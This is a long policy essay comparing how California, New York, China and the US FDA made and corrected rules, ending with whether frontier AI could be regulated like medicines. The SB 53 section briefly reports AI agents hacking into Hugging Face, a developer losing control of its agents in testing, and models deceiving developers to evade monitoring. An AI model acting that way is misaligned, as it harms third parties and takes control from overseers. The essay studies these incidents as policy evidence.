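Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly one year after vetoing the first, and it took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or makes false statements about its risks, but the developer chooses most of the safeguards.

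| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Liability | The state could sue when a breach caused harm, with fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later breaches | No liability for harm that a model causes, and fines of up to $1 million per violation |
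| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to switch a model off completely before they began training it | No such duty |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one against a developer that had spent $100 million on computing to train a model. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Its 15-day reporting deadline is also lenient compared with the shortest deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice.

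SB 53 does not answer Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, which was that it targeted only the biggest models. It has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so a cheap, specialised model can still fall below it however dangerous it is. If targeting only the biggest models was an error in 2024, Newsom repeated it when he signed SB 53 in 2025. SB 53 did drop the strictest duties, which was the change that mattered to developers.

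The expert report gave him a better reason for some of the other changes. It favoured transparency, and SB 53 requires a good deal of it, while also strongly protecting employees who report dangers. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), large developers must let staff report dangers anonymously and give them monthly updates on their complaints. If an employee claims retaliation, the employer must disprove it.

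But the experts had also wanted outsiders to verify companies' claims, and legislators removed the independent audits that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required from 2030. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to tech industry lobbying. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, so the industry was again divided. A separate California proposal, SB 813, would create licensed private auditors.

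Removing the audits comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than anything in Colorado. The industry had pushed for the change, and the governor's own experts had defined the public interest differently. The remaining doubt is whether Newsom would have signed a bill with audits. If he would have, the lobbying deprived the public of a safeguard. If he would have vetoed it, legislators gave up the audits to get a law at all.

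California's politicians also have their own reasons, apart from lobbying, to keep AI companies happy. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit of billions of dollars into a surplus.

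### The yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to assess every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer still fit the technology, and to recommend changes. The department considers scientific evidence, federal and international standards, and comments from interested groups. If developers learned to build equally capable models with 10^25 operations, it could recommend a lower computing threshold.

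A recommendation to change California's definitions becomes law only if the legislature passes a bill, and ordinary California bills take effect on 1 January of the following year. A recommendation made in January 2027 would therefore normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. The European Commission can move its threshold by delegated act within months, subject to a veto. California's method better protects the definitions from a regulator under pressure, but frontier models can change a lot in a year.

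The review is also too narrow. It covers only which companies the law should apply to, but the first serious problem with SB 53 concerned what those companies have to report.

### SB 53's first year

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an attack that SB 53 did not cover (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and a developer could easily argue that the attack did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

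Wiener called the gap a mistake. SB 1047 might have done better, because its definition included a model acting on its own in ways nobody had requested. But it too covered such behaviour only if it increased the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed whether the behaviour was covered under either bill.

OpenAI responded in August by asking California to strengthen the law. It proposed that developers monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but now wanted a wider law than the one California had. The proposal was a sensible response to evidence, and it would also bind OpenAI's competitors. However, its wording is narrow and might not have covered Anthropic's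 visa incident, since submitting a form need not involve breaking in or taking anything.

The state's main legal action after the attack relied on older laws. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing dangerous models in an environment it knew was flawed and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It uses the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been announced by early December.

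According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports of its agents' behaviour, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state obtained the figure by investigating after a scandal, although SB 53 was meant to bring such evidence to light routinely. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages, and withheld details of the remaining incidents.

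OpenAI denies being uncooperative. Its spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory had found. The second point is fair, given Anthropic's incidents, but it is a better reason to sue other companies as well than to sue none of them. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

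One advantage of the older laws is that Bonta can use them to ask the court for orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, whereas the main remedy in SB 53 is a fine. The fines he seeks are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both of the named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, which could make the total much larger.

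From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, and the attorney general must publish one of whistleblowers' reports. Both summaries will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents happened but not which companies had them.

Ziosi and colleagues want California to build more capacity to evaluate models and to get enough information about serious incidents. This may be too obvious, but it seems right to me, because the state has little of either.

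Several people who worked on their report have since taken jobs with organisations it concerns. Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, an adviser to the project is at OpenAI, and one of the writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services. The writer's move may help the state judge what companies send it. The moves to Anthropic and OpenAI show that few people understand these questions and that the companies can afford to hire many of them.

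### New York's agreed amendments

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. After lobbying by the tech industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back, as Ha (2025) reports in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. Hochul signed the original bill in December in exchange for legislators' promise to pass her changes in the new year. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The whole law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

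Hochul's stated reason was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She did not claim that the models were safer than legislators had thought. The amendments brought the law closer to SB 53, so companies do not have to follow two different sets of definitions.

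MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law, unlike earlier drafts, does not require outside audits or protect whistleblowers. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amendments replaced a test based on computing spending with California's revenue test, so the full set of duties applies to fewer companies. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much stricter than California's 15 days.

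New York changed its law in a more orderly way than Colorado. Everybody knew what the amendments would be when Hochul signed, and they took three months instead of two years. But this was because the governor and legislative leaders had settled the argument in private. The later votes mostly confirmed their agreement, with the state Senate passing the amendments by 58 votes to 1.

New York also created a permanent office that can write rules, which California lacks. The office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and large developers will pay fees towards its costs. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's power to make and enforce rules under the Act as broad. State agencies normally take comments on a proposed rule for 60 days, so the office could clarify a vague duty or ask for more detail in reports within months, without waiting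 for the legislature, but it cannot restore the audits that legislators removed.

The office will be open to pressure both to cut useless questions from a form and to leave out questions that embarrass companies. Few people outside the industry are likely to read either proposal. Bankers have lobbied the same department for years, so it has practice dealing with companies that know more than it does. It will still have to compete with California and the AI companies to hire people who understand frontier models.

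Davis Polk notes that the office can accept a federal law or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. If the Super Intelligence Force designs a strict reporting system, companies could file one report instead of two and New York would lose nothing. If the federal system is weaker, the office will have to decide whether to accept it and give up the 72-hour deadline, or to keep asking for its own reports. The FRONTIER Act could take that decision away from New York, because the bill would override state laws of this kind.

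## China: fast rules and fast reversals without independent checks

Colorado stopped enforcing its AI law after xAI went to court, and New York's new office cannot restore the audits that legislators removed. Regulators in China rarely meet such obstacles. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, proposed rules for generative AI in April 2023, and they took effect four months later. That December another regulator published strict draft rules for video games, then removed them from its website 32 days later, after investors had sold off the industry's shares.

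### Why policy swings

Chinese technology policy has tended to be lenient for a long time, then suddenly turn severe, then ease again. In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, attributes this pattern to how information travels between the top leaders, regulators, companies and the public.

China's leaders are powerful generalists who leave the details to agencies, whose officials depend on their superiors for promotion. When the leaders want growth, an official gains little by reporting that a fast-growing company is doing harm. Companies lobby the leaders and exploit gaps between agencies, while censorship muffles complaints from customers and workers. The leaders therefore tend to hear about a problem only once it has become a crisis.

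They then launch a campaign. Agencies that had kept quiet now compete to show loyalty, which also expands their powers. Courts seldom restrain them, so they tend to go too far. Zhang sees the same sequence in Wuhan at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when local officials ignored or suppressed doctors' warnings for weeks before the national government imposed drastic lockdowns.

In 2022, before the last stage had happened, Zhang wrote that the economic cost might lead regulators to relax. They did, which is evidence for the theory. But under the theory, the leaders also adapt to whichever of growth, stability or nationalism seems most pressing. It can therefore explain almost any change afterwards, but is less useful for predicting when the next one will come.

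### The platform campaign

The severe phase began with Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba. Ant earned almost 90% of its revenue from financial services but called itself a technology company, which helped it avoid the rules for banks. Its founder, Jack Ma, accused China's state banks of a "pawn shop" mentality in a speech in Shanghai on 24 October 2020. On 2 November four financial regulators published draft rules on small online loans, and the next day the Shanghai stock exchange halted Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history.

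The regulators had a real problem to solve, because a company that arranges loans with a bank's money can earn fees on them and lose nothing when borrowers default. The draft required such companies to fund at least 30% of each joint loan, so if losses were shared in proportion, a default on 1,000 yuan would cost the company at least 300 yuan. But China's central bank had been drafting tighter rules for companies like Ant since 2018, and as late as May 2020 the government was still promising a "cautious and tolerant" approach. The evidence of risk was at least two years old, and the offence Ma gave to senior leaders seems to have determined the timing.

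The competition case against Alibaba also started slowly and then moved fast. A rival, JD.com, accused Alibaba in 2015 of forcing merchants to choose between the two platforms. The competition regulator opened an investigation five years later, on 24 December 2020. Less than four months after that, it fined Alibaba almost $2.8 billion. A similar case against Meituan, a food-delivery company, brought the total fines to $3.3 billion.

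The campaign spread well beyond lending and competition. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration announced an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York, and ordered app stores to remove its app. Some demands had a weak legal basis. The central bank proposed breaking up payment companies, which China's competition law did not provide for. The competition regulator sent Alibaba 16 requests, many of them unrelated to competition, and the company thanked the regulators for the fine it received.

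Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion of market value between 2020 and 2022, according to *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024). The campaign was probably not the only cause, since the pandemic and a property slump hurt the economy in the same period. The retreat was public by July 2023, when Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that the country's second-ranking leader had given the big platforms a "boost shot". In early 2025, during a trade war, the South China Morning Post described a "charm offensive" in which top officials praised the platforms for creating jobs.

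### Two versions of the generative AI rules

The Cyberspace Administration published its draft rules on generative AI during this retreat, on 11 April 2023, and took comments until 10 May. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, appeared in July and took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng compare the two texts clause by clause in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Two law firm publications, Davis Wright Tremaine's *China Issues Generative AI Regulations* (2023) and Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead*, describe some of the same changes.

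| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final version, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Services offered to "the public", which the draft left undefined | Services offered to the public in China, including foreign ones, but not research or companies' internal use |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve it |
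| Accuracy of answers | Providers must ensure it | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve it |
| Illegal answers | Retrain the model within three months so that it does not repeat them | Stop and remove them at once and report them to the regulator, with no retraining deadline |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban removed |
| Checking users' real names | Required | Removed |
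| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or suspension or termination of the service | Suspension, with no fines set in the Measures |

The final version also requires only services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and register before launch. Zhang regards this as a licensing system and in 2024 called China the only country with one for generative AI. By early September 2023 officials had approved services from 11 companies.

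Not every change favoured the companies. Users now share the duty to uphold "core socialist values", and inspectors can demand technical and data support from providers. Sun and Zeng read the final rules as requiring providers to hand over their actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft had asked only for descriptions.

According to Sun and Zeng, AI companies including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime pushed for the softer version, as did research institutes linked to the industry ministry, and their comments appear to have influenced the text. Han Kun Law Offices (2023), a Chinese firm, also attributes the substantial revision to public feedback. There was pressure inside the government too. The Cyberspace Administration wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the ministries responsible for science and industry, joined it in issuing the final version. Zhang concludes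 that officials who wanted to develop AI had prevailed over those who wanted strict control. A Chinese legal scholar whom Zhang quotes called the failure to develop AI "the biggest threat to our national security".

Some of the softening was a sensible correction. The draft required something no company could do, because developers train models on enormous amounts of internet text and nobody can guarantee that all of it is accurate. The consultation revealed this before the rule did any damage. Removing the ban on profiling is much harder to defend on these grounds, because a company can choose not to profile its users. The industry ministry's institutes supported the companies, and the Cyberspace Administration defended the state's interest in controlling what chatbots say. Nobody of comparable influence seems to have defended users' privacy.

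### What "interim" means

Companies can see from the word "interim" in the title that the rules may change. The label is honest, and it makes revision easier because officials can replace the Measures without admitting they were wrong. But Zhang points out that a lenient rule encourages investment only if investors expect it to last, and they have less reason to trust a rule labelled temporary.

Officials can also change how the Measures work without rewriting them. The Measures prohibit companies from infringing intellectual property when they train models but do not define infringement, which leaves the question to courts and later rules. A national standards committee was preparing 48 standards, three of them on generative AI, and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had proposed a wider AI law. Sun and Zeng note that this proposal was not limited to services for the public, so it could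 bring companies that the Measures had exempted back under regulation.

The gaps matter more for frontier AI than the wording on accuracy. Zou and Zhang, who also studied the Measures, say the rules focus mainly on the safety and security of information content. Angela Zhang warned in 2024 that some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous capabilities, and that intense competition was leading companies to give safety lower priority. The head of Baidu said in January 2024 that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models, of which only about 40 had regulatory approval. Many of the others may not have needed it, since the Measures do not cover research or services for businesses. A regulator that checks a chatbot's political answers may learn very little about whether the model could help someone attack a power station.

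### The video-game draft

On 22 December 2023, the National Press and Publication Administration published draft rules to limit the time and money people spend on online games. The draft banned rewards for daily logins and repeated purchases, and required spending caps and pop-up warnings about "irrational consumption" (TechNode, *Draft gaming regulations cause sharp fall in NetEase and Tencent share prices*, 2023; South China Morning Post, *China to tighten controls on video gaming industry*). Tencent's shares fell by 12% and NetEase's by almost 25%. Fortune (2023) cites a Bloomberg calculation that the industry lost about $80 billion in value.

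Officials began to soften their message within three days. On the Monday the regulator approved 105 new games, including some from Tencent and NetEase, and an industry association said this showed that the authorities "actively support" online games, according to a second report by Fortune (2023). In early January, *Beijing reportedly removes a key official responsible for video games* (Lim, 2024) described the departure of an official whose agency had surprised the market. The consultation closed on 22 January, and the next day Reuters found that the draft had disappeared from the agency's website (Ye, 2024, *China regulator removes draft video game rules from website; shares jump*). PocketGamer.biz's *Stock prices jump as China backtracks on gaming restrictions* took this to mean the agency would at least rewrite the rules and might drop them.

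The fall in share prices was poor evidence that the draft was wrong. The rules aimed to make players spend less, so investors who expected them to work would have sold their shares. The draft might still have been too strict. Daily rewards are harmless for many players, and a cap that protects a teenager may only annoy an adult. A trial of the caps in a few games could have helped settle this. The agency instead removed the draft without publishing any evidence that it was too strict, and no other public evidence shows that the removal corrected an error.

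The official's reported removal may have a longer-lasting effect than the loss of the draft. If officials believe that proposing strict rules can end a career, they have another reason to keep quiet about harm, which is how Zhang's cycle begins.

### Newer rules for platforms and AI

Since then the government has begun to tighten again. In October 2025 it started a campaign against self-defeating competition between platforms, with a list of 49 banned practices in eight categories, including manipulating a platform's rules and violating consumers' rights. According to Caixin Global's *To Save Its Economy, China Must Put an End to Self-Defeating Competition* (2026), officials used hotels and restaurants as a testing ground. This was a more careful start than in the 2020 campaign, because mistakes in two industries do less harm than mistakes across the whole economy.

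New rules on AI services that interact with people in a humanlike way took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Alibaba would disable their humanlike custom agents ahead of the rules. Users may be safer without these products, but withdrawing them makes it harder to tell whether the rules are too strict.

### What the speed depends on

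Chinese agencies can move quickly partly because they hold broad powers. Seven government bodies issued the generative AI rules without a vote in the legislature. In February 2023, before there was a draft of the rules, officials told Tencent and Ant to keep ChatGPT off their platforms.

Chinese regulators also face little risk from the courts. Zhang reports that companies have a legal right to challenge an agency but that few use it. In the United States, a judge threw out two competition cases against Facebook in June 2021, two months after Alibaba accepted its record fine. Whatever the merits of either case, the American agencies had to persuade an independent judge.

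China also lacks the check that independent critics provide. Twenty-eight American organisations could publicly ask the president to release his AI framework, but censorship limits how far comparable groups in China can press a complaint. Small merchants and delivery workers had grievances against the platforms for years, and Zhang writes that some workers resorted to protests, or even suicide, to draw attention to theirs.

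In any country, companies can complain sooner than the people they harm, but the gap is wider without independent critics. China's leaders can see a fall in share prices within hours, while complaints about a rule that is too lax may take years to reach anyone powerful. The Chinese system therefore corrects overly strict rules faster than lax ones. Changes to unpublished or newly published drafts suggest the same bias. The first draft of China's e-commerce law, in 2017, had eight provisions protecting data, most of which disappeared after intensive lobbying by technology companies. That resembles corrosive capture, though the leaders wanted e-commerce to grow and might have removed the provisions anyway.

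### Learning or swinging

Defenders of the Chinese approach can point to evidence that its regulators learn from earlier rules. Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy whom Zhang cites, thinks the United States could learn from the way China regulates one application at a time and then builds on the result. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force from March 2022, made companies register their algorithms with the government. The Cyberspace Administration reused that register for its deepfake rules in January 2023 and then for its generative AI rules. China made these three related sets of rules in under two years, which few Western regulators have done for AI.

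The platform campaign also led the government to raise the rank of the competition bureau, which it reportedly planned to expand from about 40 officials to 100, and then to 150 within five years. With more staff, the bureau might act on a complaint like JD.com's before it becomes a scandal.

Zhang argues that regulatory campaigns overshoot and then fade, so companies learn to wait for them to end. Investors learn to expect surprises, and Zhang reports that erratic policy discouraged them from funding consumer technology even though the government said it wanted innovation. Companies can plan for a strict or lenient rule much more easily than for one whose survival depends on what leaders are most worried about next year.

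Chinese regulators seem to learn well about details, such as whether a company can guarantee the accuracy of its training data, because companies are free to tell them about problems. But policy on the larger question of how strict to be swings back and forth, because China's leaders decide that and few people can safely tell them early that they are wrong.

For frontier AI, the errors that take longest to discover are also the most dangerous. Suppose engineers at a Chinese company found that its new model could break into critical software. The government could order the company to withdraw the model within a day, faster than any Western regulator could defend such an order in court. But the engineers would first have to report the danger, and an official would have to pass the report upwards when the leaders wanted AI to grow.

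## The US Food and Drug Administration in 2020: three errors corrected within months

Chinese regulators can change course quickly because few people can stop them, but they often hear about harm late. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines, vaccines and medical tests companies may sell, has to answer to courts, Congress and a critical press. In the first half of 2020 it made three wrong decisions about Covid-19, one too strict and two too lax, and reversed all of them within three months.

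### Emergency use authorisation

Ordinarily a company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, which takes years of trials. In an emergency, the FDA can instead issue an emergency use authorisation, which gives temporary permission based on weaker evidence. The agency's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) sets out the procedure. The health secretary first declares that circumstances justify emergency use. The agency can then authorise a product if the disease is serious, if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", if the known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and if no adequate approved alternative is available. It can decide within hours or days when it has already seen the data.

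The permission requires that, as far as the emergency allows, doctors and patients be told what is known and unknown about the product, and that patients be told they can refuse it. Makers of unapproved products must also keep records and let the agency inspect them, and the agency can require reports of side effects.

The agency must review each authorisation periodically and can revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria or if public safety requires it. It must publish its reasons for granting or revoking an authorisation. *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Berman and Zettler, 2021) explains that the lower standard for emergency authorisation gives the agency flexibility but also lets in products with less robust evidence behind them. Some authorisations will therefore turn out to be mistakes, so the power to revoke them is important.

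### Laboratories that could not use their own tests

On 4 February 2020 the health secretary declared that emergency use of coronavirus tests was justified. Friends of Cancer Research's *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* explains that this let the agency authorise tests it reasonably believed might work, without waiting for full approval. But the procedure hindered laboratories that had designed their own tests, because they could not use them on patients until the agency had authorised them.

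The bar lasted a little over three weeks, until the end of the month. The agency then issued a policy, listed in LexisNexis' *FDA Emergency Use Authorizations*, that let laboratories certified for complex work start testing before they had an authorisation.

This error was easy to discover because laboratories with tests they could not use saw the problem at once and could tell the agency. The damage is much harder to measure, since it consists of infections that nobody detected. The agency corrected its rule quickly by normal standards, but an epidemic can grow a great deal in three weeks. If infections double every four days, one case becomes 64 in 24 days.

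The agency then made applying easier by publishing a template that showed laboratories how to validate a test. It had authorised 163 diagnostic tests by 31 July, according to CLP Magazine's *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing*. Two of its officials, Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, later wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that governments should plan in advance to share patient specimens as soon as a new threat appears.

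### Antibody tests sold without review

Antibody tests check for signs of past infection. On 16 March the agency let manufacturers sell them without review if they validated the tests themselves and notified the agency. The agency had just been too strict about another kind of test, but this policy was too lax.

Accuracy matters for these tests because, when few people have been infected, most positive results from a poor test can be wrong. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus, and a poor test detects 90% of past infections but also gives a positive result to 10% of people who were never infected. It will correctly identify 45 people and wrongly identify 95. About two in three people who test positive would be wrong to think they had already had the disease, and some might take risks as a result.

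In early May, about seven weeks after the original policy, the agency reversed it. Manufacturers now had to apply for authorisation and submit their data within 10 business days of notifying the agency that they had validated a test. The agency also published accuracy thresholds, but laboratories could still offer their own antibody tests without authorisation, according to the American Medical Association's *What you should know on FDA's new SARS-CoV-2 antibody test rules*. The agency's announcement, *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests* by Shah and Shuren, presented the change as part of a continuing effort to balance risks and benefits.

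Shuren, who ran the agency's medical device centre, was blunter in February 2021. In a second *New England Journal of Medicine* article, he and Stenzel, the head of the agency's office for diagnostic tests, called the March policy "flawed", according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. They said that government officials "touting the potential usefulness of these tests for reopening the economy" had helped to flood the market with tests that performed badly. The problems included falsified data, false marketing claims and tests used for the wrong purposes (Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*). Shuren and Stenzel concluded that the agency should authorise such tests before companies sell them, and that it needed a faster way to evaluate tests in the next emergency.

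Regulators seldom write so frankly about their own mistakes, and the article is strong evidence that the policy was wrong. It is weaker evidence about why, because the men who made the policy had a reason to share the blame with politicians. They also said they had always planned to revisit the policy once they had authorised several tests (BioSpace's *Concerns Over Open-Door Policy for COVID-19 Tests Cited in New FDA Letter*).

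The March policy still required manufacturers to notify the agency, so in May the agency already knew who many of the sellers were and could give them a deadline without having to find them first.

### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine is a malaria drug that doctors also prescribe for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. On 19 March 2020 President Trump said it "could be a game changer" against Covid-19, and two days later he demanded its immediate use. On 28 March the agency authorised it, along with the closely related chloroquine, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

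The Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis later published messages from the days before the decision. On the morning of 28 March, the television doctor Mehmet Oz emailed the White House's coronavirus coordinator to praise a small French study. Within the hour she forwarded his message to Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner, adding "We should talk." The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a government body that develops and buys emergency medicines, requested and received the authorisation that day. Rick Bright, who had led BARDA, objected among other things that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had never inspected. The FDA said it had tested the imported drugs. Bright was seeking reinstatement after a transfer to another agency, according to Associated Press' *US revokes emergency use of malaria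 drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020).

None of the messages is an order to authorise the drugs, and the agency had scientific grounds, which it explained in a memorandum attached to the later revocation (FDA, 2020). The drugs had stopped the virus in laboratory dishes. A brief report on 100 Chinese patients described improvement, and a French study found that 20 treated patients had less virus after six days. Doctors knew the drugs' side effects well, and many were already prescribing them for Covid-19. This evidence was thin, but "may be effective" is a low standard. Political pressure probably affected how fast the agency acted and how generously it read the studies.

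The agency's pharmacologists re-examined the laboratory evidence in May and found an error in the original reasoning. The studies had compared the total amount of drug that builds up in the lungs with the amount dissolved in the liquid around cells in a dish. They should have counted only the free drug in the body. The authorised doses would leave far too little free drug to stop the virus, and a high enough dose would have been toxic. The agency could have found the error in March, because doing so required no new data.

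In a trial of 150 patients, those who took hydroxychloroquine cleared the virus no faster than the others. The decisive evidence came from RECOVERY, a large British trial that assigned hospital patients to treatments at random. Of the 1,542 patients given hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received only the usual care. The ratio of the death rates was 1.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.26. The drug may have been harmful or made no difference, but the trial all but ruled out a worthwhile benefit.

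The investigators announced this on 5 June. The agency revoked the authorisation on 15 June, 79 days after granting it, a month after the pharmacologists' review and ten days after the trial result.

Two other sources of evidence failed. The authorisation required doctors to report what happened to each patient. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of the drug, and BARDA had received outcomes for 1,763 patients, fewer than one for every 1,300 courses. The true reporting rate is unknown because many courses may never have reached a patient. Even full reporting could not have shown whether the drug worked, because there was no comparison group. Reviewers also examined a large study based on an international patient registry, which its authors then withdrew. If the agency had relied on this study, the first large one to appear, it might have reached the right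 decision on worthless evidence.

### Resisting pressure, with one lapse

Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, tried to get the revocation reversed. Steven Hatfill, a volunteer adviser in his office, drafted a new request and chose a hospital group in Detroit to submit it, which hid the White House's part. The agency refused the request in August. Hahn told the subcommittee that Navarro had pressured him inappropriately.

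The FDA did less well with convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood. Officials at the National Institutes of Health doubted there was enough evidence, and Trump accused the agency of deliberate delay. It authorised plasma on 23 August, the day before the Republican convention. Hahn told reporters that 35 of every 100 sick patients would have been saved. The 35% was actually a relative improvement over patients who had received plasma with fewer antibodies. If 10 in 100 patients would otherwise die, a 35% cut in deaths saves three or four. Scientists protested, and Hahn apologised the next day without asking the administration's permission.

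The argument over vaccines came a few weeks later. The agency wanted manufacturers to follow trial participants for a median of at least two months after their last dose before applying for authorisation, because its experts judged that side effects would show up by then. This requirement made a vaccine before the 3 November election very unlikely. The agency sent its draft guidance to the White House in September, but officials there held it up, and Trump called the guidance "a political move".

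On 6 October the agency published the two-month advice anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside vaccine advisers. Hahn warned the White House but did not ask for approval. Later that day Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, phoned to say that the formal guidance could go ahead.

Much of this account depends on Hahn, who had a reputation to repair after the plasma episode and was talking to Trump's political opponents. But emails and text messages from the time support the sequence of events. Hahn told the subcommittee that agency scientists had written the guidance and that he "totally supported the science" behind it (Stars and Stripes (2022)). He had also argued that the press would report any change to the guidance and that the public would then trust the vaccine less. The White House needed people to take the vaccine, so even those trying to overrule the agency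 benefited from its reputation for independence. Nine manufacturers had also strengthened the agency's position in September by promising to seek authorisation only after large trials showed that their vaccines were safe and effective.

### Why the agency could correct itself quickly

The drug was easy to judge because the harm was common and easy to count. About 1,100 of the patients in the RECOVERY comparison died, and death is an unambiguous outcome. The trial measured deaths within 28 days, so a few months were enough to judge the drug. Antibody tests were even easier to judge, because a laboratory can run them on stored blood samples whose status it already knows.

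The authorisation was also easy to withdraw. The agency did not have to amend a law, and the criteria for revoking an authorisation were the same as for granting one, so officials only had to explain why hydroxychloroquine no longer met them. The duty to publish their reasons also made it harder for them to give in quietly to Navarro, because they would have had to justify a new authorisation despite the results of the RECOVERY trial.

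Neither advantage would have helped much without staff who could assess the evidence and were willing to act on it. The agency employed its own pharmacologists and statisticians, who depended on the respect of other scientists as well as on the commissioner. Political appointees could still push through a weak authorisation, as they did with convalescent plasma.

### What frontier AI would need

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Congress that AI needed something like the FDA. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether that could work. Daniel Carpenter is a historian of the agency and co-edited the book on capture. The paper calls the FDA's method approval regulation, in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go further. The regulator can insist on good tests because it can refuse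 approval, and companies have a reason to behave well because they will need approval for their next product.

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that make this possible for medicines and ask whether frontier AI meets them.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear product to approve | A molecule, which stays the same | A model, which users can alter by further training or by connecting it to tools |
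| Known companies | Sponsors register each drug they test | Few leading developers now, but cheaper training could add many more |
| Measurable harms | Decades of data on liver damage, heart problems and so on | No established measures of catastrophic risk |
| Visible testing | Regulators see the trials and their results | Developers hold the information and have reasons to limit what they share |
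| Little secret development | Insurers and doctors rarely touch unapproved drugs | Developers could conceal new models, though very large training runs may be detectable through computing providers |

They conclude that the conditions may not yet exist but that governments could create some of them. Some have improved since 2024. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models, and several companies show their models to the US government before release. The lack of measurable harms remains the hardest problem.

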